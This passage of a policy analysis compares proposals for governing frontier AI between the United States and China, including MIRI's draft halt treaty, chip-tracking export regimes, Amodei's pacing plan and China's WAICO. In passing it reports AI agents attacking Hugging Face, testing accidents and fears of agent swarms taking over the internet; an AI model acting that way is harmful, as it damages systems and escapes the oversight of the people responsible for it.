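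(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.01 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5%.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why critics have a point when they object that the channel verifies nothing, even given its narrow purpose. It also shows a drawback of having a channel at all, because once Beijing expects a warning, silence looks suspicious, even if Washington is silent only because the company has told it nothing. Both governments would therefore need to require their own developers to report quickly. Each could do so without a treaty and without letting the other side see a model's weights.

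The same critics object that the channel leaves out other countries. An arrangement for the United States and China to warn each other would not cover an American AI agent that broke into a hospital network in Kenya. The September call addresses this in principle by asking for shared reporting of serious incidents, which developers that sell models in the European Union already have to report to the AI Office. The call also asks for inspections, but neither the 20 signatories nor the United States and China have inspected anything, so its supporters can't claim that it has achieved more than the promised phone line.

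The two arrangements would be more useful if combined. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments needed only five months to agree on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases radiation that could harm another country, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and supply data on the release. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined within a few years, partly because the convention does not limit anyone's reactors. An AI version could start from the channel that Washington and Beijing have already accepted and add a duty to send the same warning to any other country affected. This would require far less than the institution proposed in the September call, and the signatories would get information they currently have no right to.

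## A halt led by both powers: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The US–China channel does not commit either government to limiting its developers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a fifteen-article treaty under which the two governments would together run a worldwide halt to work leading towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the articles and explains the choices behind them. The halt would last until developers could do this work safely, which the researchers think might take decades. People could keep using existing AI models.

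The authors concede that no government is ready to sign. They also accept that a halt would forgo useful AI, cost companies and investors money, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They still favor a halt because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance of that would be unacceptable.

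### Why the leader cannot halt alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both powers paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years. Both delays are far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues want to allow for. Their group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, adds that a partial halt slows the most careful developers while reckless ones continue, so the new leader would probably be less cautious than the old one.

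Two years is still much more useful than six months, because the two powers could use that time to bring in everyone else, and they have more means of doing so than any other pair of countries. The institute therefore starts with Washington and Beijing and expects nearly all other states to follow.

### The rules for members

The treaty would set up an Executive Council. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

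An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a 15-member council made up of the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the other members could have outvoted the United States or China. The later version should be easier for the two powers to accept, but it gives other countries less reason to join.

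The draft agreement's central rule limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. Computing power is measured in floating-point operations, as in the EU's AI Act.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
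| Above 10^24 | Illegal | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10^23 operations. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the maximum for a new model, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

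As the last two columns show, the limits would do little unless inspectors knew where the chips were. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and house it in a declared facility. The owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors could watch with cameras and measure power use. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

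The authors think intelligence services could find a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips, partly from its power supply, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The draft restricts some AI research because better algorithms would weaken its limits on computing power. According to estimates the institute cites, they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. After three years, a legal training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. If research continued, the limits would have to keep falling until inspectors were monitoring home computers. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites and on faster AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery is allowed.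 To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The institute estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a small enough group to follow.

Verification has one large gap. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the council agreed. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would have to rely on its own intelligence services to find out what was at the site. The draft forbids members from interfering with those services.

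### The answer to small holdouts

Many critics object that some country will stay outside and build superintelligence anyway. The draft agreement addresses this mainly by trying to keep chips away from non-parties. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips, and would allow chip production only in plants they can monitor. Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries, but inspectors would watch how they used it. The chips that non-parties already own would wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

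Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies from helping with prohibited research anywhere, so a laboratory could not escape the ban by moving abroad. The ban covers funding, hosting, teaching and publishing. Former AI researchers could get paid positions in safer fields, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

The MIRI team wants to give countries an incentive to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and poorer members would get technical help. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from countries that stay out. A member could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions" against anyone close to building superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military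 strikes on hardware.

These measures could work well against a country with few chips of its own. But the team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and expects them to because most depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Its claim that no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips also assumes that the United States, China and their close allies are all members. The treaty could not operate as written without both powers, because inspectors from both must approve every training run above 10^22 operations.

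### If China stays outside

Controls on chipmaking machines would be the most effective measure against China, because the Netherlands and other suppliers could still refuse to sell them. China has been slow to replace those suppliers, so the controls could limit its computing power for several years.

They could not keep China below the draft's training limits, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country. Take the lower figure, and suppose that China put all those chips in one place and ran them at the speed assumed in the table. A run of 10^26 operations, 100 times the limit, would take

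10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14) = about 1 million seconds, or 12 days.

The ban on assistance would deprive Chinese developers of American papers and some foreign staff. That would slow them, but the technical report on DeepSeek-V3 lists only 199 authors, and China has several teams of that size. Access to the coalition's clusters would matter little to a country with large clusters of its own. Chinese companies would lose some paying customers under import bans, but people could still download open-weight models.

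The withdrawal rules would not apply to China if it never joined. If it joined and then left, members would have to persuade it to disable its data centres. The paper acknowledges that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea had far less to bargain with than China would.

### If the United States stays outside

With the United States outside, the rule on chips would work against the members. Washington could cut off the coalition's supply of American-designed chips at once, while the coalition would need years to wear down the American stock of chips. Members could refuse to make chips for American companies or to sell lithography machines to American factories, but that would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to defy the country they rely on for military support. The institute's paper suggests that Taiwan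 follow the treaty without signing, as it does with nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the United States stayed out, Taiwan would then have to join China in a chip embargo against its own protector.

The ban on assistance would also be harder to apply. Many of the world's leading AI researchers work for American companies, and a member government could order its citizens to quit but could not easily make them come home. The United States would not need the coalition's computing clusters. Import bans would have more effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue. But members would have to give up services that their own businesses use, and they could expect tariffs in return.

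Without the United States, the council would also have only one member, China, which would appoint the director-general, decide on inspections and amend the treaty alone. Few American allies would accept that. They could rewrite the article, but they would then be designing a different coalition from the one in the draft.

If the United States does join, its later withdrawal is the more realistic danger. It has left the Paris Agreement twice, and a new president might regard 12 months of dismantling data centres as an obligation the previous president had no right to accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute mentions stronger protections, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's clusters, or moving key equipment to third countries where members could seize it. It left both out of the draft, preferring minimal deterrence. Either would make it harder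 to leave, but also harder to persuade Congress or the Chinese leadership to join.

### Non-proliferation or a wartime coalition

The draft borrows much of its language from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that non-proliferation is a poor model for the agreement as a whole. The nuclear treaty keeps an existing weapon from spreading, chiefly to states and groups that others consider dangerous, while a halt has to stop everyone, including superpowers and large companies, from creating a new danger. If the leaders kept improving their models, it would become steadily harder to prevent others from gaining the same capabilities.

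The team also doubts that threats alone would be enough. It expects some powerful people to want the wealth and power that superintelligence seems to promise, whatever the risk. A coalition would therefore have to make the technology impossible to build, much as wartime allies set out to defeat an enemy rather than deter it.

Rivals have fought together before. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it in 1941. Governments will also pay heavily to survive. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output. The team expects a halt to cost far less. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, because critics could say that the threat from AI is not yet clear, does not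 come from outside and may be impossible to defeat.

The same history also shows how late such coalitions form. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany until Germany attacked it, and the United States entered the war only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the institute believes, an attack that convinced Washington and Beijing to act might leave nobody able to respond, though a smaller accident could convince them earlier. Britain's war effort was still useful during the year when neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was fighting beside it, but a halt observed by only one frontier power would lose most of its value. The need for both powers is therefore greater than the comparison suggests.

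### The Manhattan Trap

Rivals might cooperate before any attack if they thought carefully about what winning the race would mean. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. These people believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

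Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs make the race itself dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the system was finished. If spies could steal the research, the leader would lose its advantage. A decisive advantage would require very fast progress, since slow progress would let others catch up. But fast progress leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled system could let the few people in charge of it overpower their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

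They illustrate the choice with a simple game. Applied to the United States and China, with higher numbers better, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Suppose Washington thinks the chance that China holds back is p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Washington does better to hold back when

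10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9, which is about 11%.

Restraint could therefore make sense even if inspections were far from perfect. But that depends on how bad it would be to win alone. If racing against a China that holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, Washington would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back for restraint to make sense. If it were worth 10 or more, racing would always be at least as good as restraint, however reliable the inspections. After the September summit, President Trump stressed the American lead and refused to slow down, which suggests that he values winning much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

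They also show how a government that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, with results they consider equally bad. They would go ahead, but they would wait if inspections cut the chance of China building one below 10%. An American government with these fears would therefore stop only once China was in the agreement.

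The hardest practical problem is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out arms control for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look alike. They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, which they expect to require very large projects, separate from ordinary commercial work.

The MIRI draft's limits would stop companies from training many ordinary commercial models, and its 16-chip rule would also cover military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but they admit that some members might find unequal treatment unfair.

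### How quickly a member should be able to leave

Finke recommends letting members leave a halt on four months' notice so that they can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. He assumes that all NATO members and China have joined and that only weaker states remain outside. If one of those states obtained enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre, a member that gave notice when construction began could resume its own development in time to stay ahead. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

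Finke also wants an exit clause because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a member with no acceptable way to leave is more likely to break the rules. He thinks that even without an exit clause, a member might argue under the law of treaties that an outsider's progress was a fundamental change of circumstances.

The MIRI draft requires three times as much notice as Finke's rule and makes the departing country give up the means to race, whereas Finke's rule lets that country start racing again. Finke's rule is safer for a member that fears falling behind, but it makes the halt less durable, because if either frontier power gave notice, the other would probably do the same. Four months' notice would also be too long if the outsider were the United States or China, which already have the data centres.

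### Objections about trust and sovereignty

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a similar treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI is likely to struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party political systems. The same doubt applies to parts of the MIRI draft. The draft promises whistleblowers confidentiality and asylum, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre would first have to get out of the country. China's national agency for policing research would answer to the same party leadership that had ordered the secret project. An American agency would also answer to the president, but Congress, courts and journalists would make a secret harder to keep.

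Other members would give up more control than the two powers. A British or Indian laboratory that wanted to train a modest research model on 16 chips for more than a week would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. The two governments could amend the treaty without a vote by other members, who could only make recommendations.

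India might object to the agreement as it has to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it refuses to sign, because a few powerful states would be writing rules for the rest. Scher and colleagues expect countries with substantial military or economic power to join only if the agreement serves their interests, and their draft allows more seats on the council. But the council decides by consensus, so each new member could veto inspections and any change to the limits.

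## One power inside and the other outside: American-led and Chinese-led coalitions

The halt proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cannot work unless both the United States and China join. Other proposals are less demanding and are designed to work with one of them outside. Under most of these, the United States and its allies would adopt common safety rules and use their control of advanced chips to keep China behind or persuade it to join later. China has founded its own coalition in Shanghai, which the United States has not joined.

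### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest American-led design, a Secure Chips Agreement that would serve as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. The nuclear treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not accept international inspections. Members of the chips agreement would likewise refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not follow the safety rules of a new International AI Agency. The rules would cover the largest training runs and might require companies to assess the risks before training, protect the model against theft and let independent testers examine it. A country that later complied could buy chips again.

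Belfield argues that a handful of members would be enough, because the key chip suppliers are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with six to 59 for each kind of dual-use nuclear equipment. A country that lost access could not rely on its stockpile for long, since new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Most of the electronics industry would be unaffected, because the chips involved make up about one in 400,000 of all chips.

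Members would build the system in four phases. They would begin by giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Next, the last recorded owner would answer for any chip that went missing, and auditors would check chips at random. Suppose they check one in every thousand. If smugglers have diverted 10,000 chips, the chance that the auditors pick none of them is

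0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

If smugglers have diverted only 100 chips, random checks have about a 90% chance of missing them. The checks would expose a large diversion, though, and that may be good enough because a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips.

In the third phase, chipmakers would build controls into the hardware. The time a chip takes to reply to an encrypted message could show roughly where it is, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be 1,000 kilometres away were 9,000 kilometres away, its reply would arrive about 80 milliseconds late. Other features could limit how fast chips exchange data, or slow a chip down unless it kept receiving a signed permit. Members would cut off non-participants only in the fourth phase.

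Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger at American export controls, and American and allied fears that Chinese inspectors would spy. Members would have little to threaten China with, since the United States already denies it the best chips. They could offer to lift the export controls in return for inspections, but China may not want that. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that, to develop its own industry, China has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which President Trump was willing to sell.

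The agreement would have more effect on countries that buy many chips and make none, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It could stop them from becoming what Belfield calls compute havens, where developers go to escape regulation. He expects such countries to resent the rules, and he accepts that critics could call the agreement unfair, as they have called the nuclear treaty.

American policy has moved away from the idea since Belfield wrote. The Biden administration drew up a rule that would have set conditions on chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*).

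### Chips for Peace and Pax Silica

In 2024, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar coalition called Chips for Peace. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology.

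A promise to share AI gives poorer countries a reason to join, but the technology could be misused. Dodge and Hochberg point out that technology and trained staff from Atoms for Peace sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Members of Chips for Peace could reduce that risk by sharing AI as a hosted service, which they could cut off, instead of handing over model weights or large numbers of chips.

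The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that has no safety rules. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and computing. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. The department has since expanded the group, and 35 countries have signed a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to AInauten's *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. According to the same summary, Washington has weakened its offer by controlling exports of its own advanced models erratically and by underestimating how widely Chinese open-weight models are spreading.

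Pax Silica already includes several of the countries that a Secure Chips Agreement would need. Its members could in theory agree to sell advanced chips only to countries that require safety tests. But Washington would be asking other governments to impose duties it has not imposed at home. On 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled a voluntary accord under which technology companies pledged to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and set up independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding", as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports.

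### Amodei's plan to slow down within the American lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for both safety rules in the United States and pressure on China in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei 2026). He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI systems have been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer of 2026, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

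Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he does not want them to halt training. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for other companies.

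Under the plan in Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, according to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Amodei thinks that if they slowed further, Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If those projects nonetheless kept control of their systems, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent Chinese developers from copying American models. NDTV quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible". On this view, a bigger lead also makes the world safer because it gives careful developers more time.

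Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from these measures, so his claims are worth checking against other sources. Bauschard, a critic who accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, objects that Amodei never defines "leading". China may be ahead in factories, energy or robotics while it trails in models, and a higher benchmark score does not mean a country can build more drones. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to a decisive system. Katzke and Futerman identify the same danger in their analysis of the race.

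A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Yet Amodei also writes in the essay that pacing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that his description of China as a grave danger makes that cooperation less likely.

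Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling and then give up the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. If throttling meant tighter limits on chips, the threat could also do Americans considerable harm, because China could respond by withholding rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and much other equipment.

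### How long a lead lasts

Amodei's ceiling follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that the leader is L months ahead, the rival keeps a steady pace, and the leader slows to a fraction r of that pace. Each month the rival gains one month of progress and the leader gains r, so the gap shrinks by 1 − r. The rival catches up after

L ÷ (1 − r) months.

If a leader with a seven-month lead slowed to half pace, a rival at full pace would catch up in 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months. The table gives the results for other cases, in months.

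| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Half pace | Three-quarters pace | Nine-tenths pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 | 70 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 36 | 90 |
| 13 months | 13 | 26 | 52 | 130 |

Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured lead because American companies often wait months to release their best models. The third row shows the result. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei now says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months.

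The long periods on the right of the table are much longer than the delay they produce. In the half-pace case, the leader makes seven months of progress in 14 months, so it reaches the meeting point seven months later than it would have at full speed. At nine-tenths pace, the rival needs 70 months to catch up and the leader makes 63 months of progress in that time, so the delay is again seven months. Whatever the pace, a leader that slows until its rival catches up delays the frontier by exactly L months. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. By this arithmetic, a seven-month lead cannot provide even one extra year.

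Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has already taken, including delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. If every American developer did the same and nothing else changed, the lead would shrink by about 1.4 months. That has not happened, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

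Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If American developers release a new generation every six months and the wait simply adds to that time, a two-month wait would cut their pace to three-quarters of what it was, and a three-month wait would cut it to two-thirds. A seven-month lead over a rival that kept the original pace would then last 28 months with the shorter wait and 21 with the longer one. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

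The formula assumes that both sides would otherwise progress steadily. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a rival that does not slow down will accelerate, and the lead will run out sooner than the table shows.

### Chips, copying and open-weight models

Export controls help the leader by slowing the follower. If American developers slow to a fraction r of their previous pace and Chinese developers slow to a fraction q, the Chinese developers close a lead of L months in L ÷ (q − r) months. With a seven-month lead and the Americans at half pace, lowering q from 1 to 0.9 lengthens the catch-up time from 14 months to 17.5. If q also fell to one-half, the Chinese developers would never catch up. But the seven-month gap developed while export controls were already in force, so only tighter controls would lower q below 1.

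The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese rent abroad. From past returns to computing power, it estimates that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each is worth about three months. American laboratories could then give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of lead, and a rule that halved the Chinese laboratories' computing power would lengthen the lead by the same amount.

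Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and NDTV reports that the Trump administration has held back from harsher action against smuggling there, partly because of a truce under which Beijing keeps exporting rare earths. China's own chips can't yet replace American ones. An analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper projects that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that observers at the Shanghai AI conference found Chinese developers adapting to the chip shortage.

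**Copying the leader's models.** Developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to KPBS. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. IFP estimates that China's shortage of computing power should set it back 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than this in total from following the leader, because its laboratories can also buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, hear about research results and steal secrets.

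A follower that depends on the leader will also slow when the leader does. Suppose that half of Chinese progress comes from following American work. If Americans drop to half pace, Chinese developers drop to three-quarters, and a seven-month lead lasts

7 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months.

The delay at the frontier is then 14 months instead of seven, which would meet Amodei's lower target of a year. The share of one-half is a guess. IFP estimated how much distillation shortens the Chinese lag, not how fast Chinese developers would move without it. Still, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead.

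American companies have recently made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and resellers in China already provide access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming ability, the skill most useful for cyberattacks and for building better AI, because the model's code and actions remain visible.

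Delaying releases would reduce copying further. If American companies kept new models in-house for an extra six months, Chinese developers would be learning from models roughly six months older. This would protect the American lead but would not slow development of the most capable systems. Such systems caused several of the 2026 accidents during testing, before they were released.

**Open-weight releases.** The catch-up formula gives the time until China reaches the leader's level. If a Chinese company then publishes its weights, every government, company and criminal group with enough chips to run the model reaches that level at the same time. The lead that matters for misuse is therefore the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models, which has averaged about four months since January 2026. An American slowdown to half pace would close that gap in eight months. Chinese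 releases help American laboratories somewhat, since they can study the new methods that Chinese developers publish, but cheap Chinese models also compete for the customers whose payments finance American research.

An American-led coalition can do nothing about this directly. It could withhold chips from countries that want to train models, but running a published model takes far less computing power than training one.

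### Is an agreement with China worth having?

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any arms control on AI. In their view, courts and regulators in the United States would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They argue that China favours international rules because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They also think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no change in any inventory. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section of their article, which contains this argument. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, on its own authority and by pressing its allies.

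Some historical evidence supports them. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and three years later a Chinese company sold Pakistan parts for uranium enrichment. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. Their survey leaves out the agreements that rivals kept. For example, the Soviet Union never tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere after the 1963 treaty that banned such tests, which other countries could easily detect.

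The paper's case against verification is also hard to reconcile with the policy it recommends. To deny China computing power, American officials would have to track chips across borders, including those already sold, and know who rents them in foreign data centres. Much the same records would help to check an agreed limit on training. Denial is easier than verification in one respect, since it does not need China's permission to look inside Chinese data centres. But the paper acknowledges that officials do not yet enforce today's controls rigorously enough to stop diversion, and outside estimates suggest the West's advantage in chips will begin to erode in only five to ten years.

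The Indian Express argues the opposite, that no regime for the most capable systems can succeed without China. Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and rules that bind only Western companies don't cover them. Excluding China would also encourage it to build a rival bloc with its own standards. The article draws on UN talks about cyberspace, where experts from rival powers agreed in 2015 on 11 norms of responsible behaviour, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. After the talks broke down in 2017, two competing groups formed, but both reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

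The cyber precedent shows that adversaries can agree on principles when they negotiate together. It is weaker evidence that they can agree on binding limits, because the norms are voluntary and took about a decade to write. The Indian Express accepts that negotiators will not have that long with AI. It wants middle powers to act now and build rules that both the United States and China can join later.

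Whether an American-led agreement is useful without China depends partly on its aim. Common tests among American allies, or a ban on selling chips to unregulated data centres, would be useful because they would cover the developers that have led since 2023 and neither requires trust in Beijing. A slowdown without China would be worth less, because it could last only until China caught up. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would be worth least, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

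### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang presented it alongside a thirteen-point plan for developing and governing AI, according to Carnegie (2026). President Xi Jinping promoted WAICO at the same conference a year later, when China formally launched it. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* reports that WAICO is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western country.

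China's stated aims appeal to countries that feel shut out of Western technology. Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and promised to help align global rules and technical standards through the organisation. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American export controls, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. He presented open-source AI as a historic opportunity for developing countries. *AI Diplomacy Divides the World* by Chen (2026) describes WAICO and Pax Silica as rival camps that will probably force countries to choose between them.

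None of these aims requires power over AI companies, and Chinese leaders have talked about cooperation much more than about inspections or penalties. *Two Symphonies, One World* compares WAICO to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security forum that China co-founded in 2001 and has shaped ever since. The forum works by consensus and does not interfere in its members' domestic affairs. If WAICO follows the same design, it could publish standards and run training programmes, but it could not order a developer to delay a model.

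Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a way for Beijing to obtain technology and slow the United States. The risk of delay seems small while the United States stays outside, since WAICO's rules would not apply to American laboratories. The spread of technology is a more realistic risk, because members that buy American chips or models could share them with Chinese partners unless export licences forbid it.

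### What WAICO could do without American developers

Setting standards is the most promising work for a Chinese-led group. China already requires labels on AI-generated content at home, and members could adopt the same format. They could also agree on tests for models in languages that American benchmarks cover poorly, and keep a shared record of failures in the Chinese open-weight models that their hospitals, banks and ministries use. The record would be less complete without American reports but still useful.

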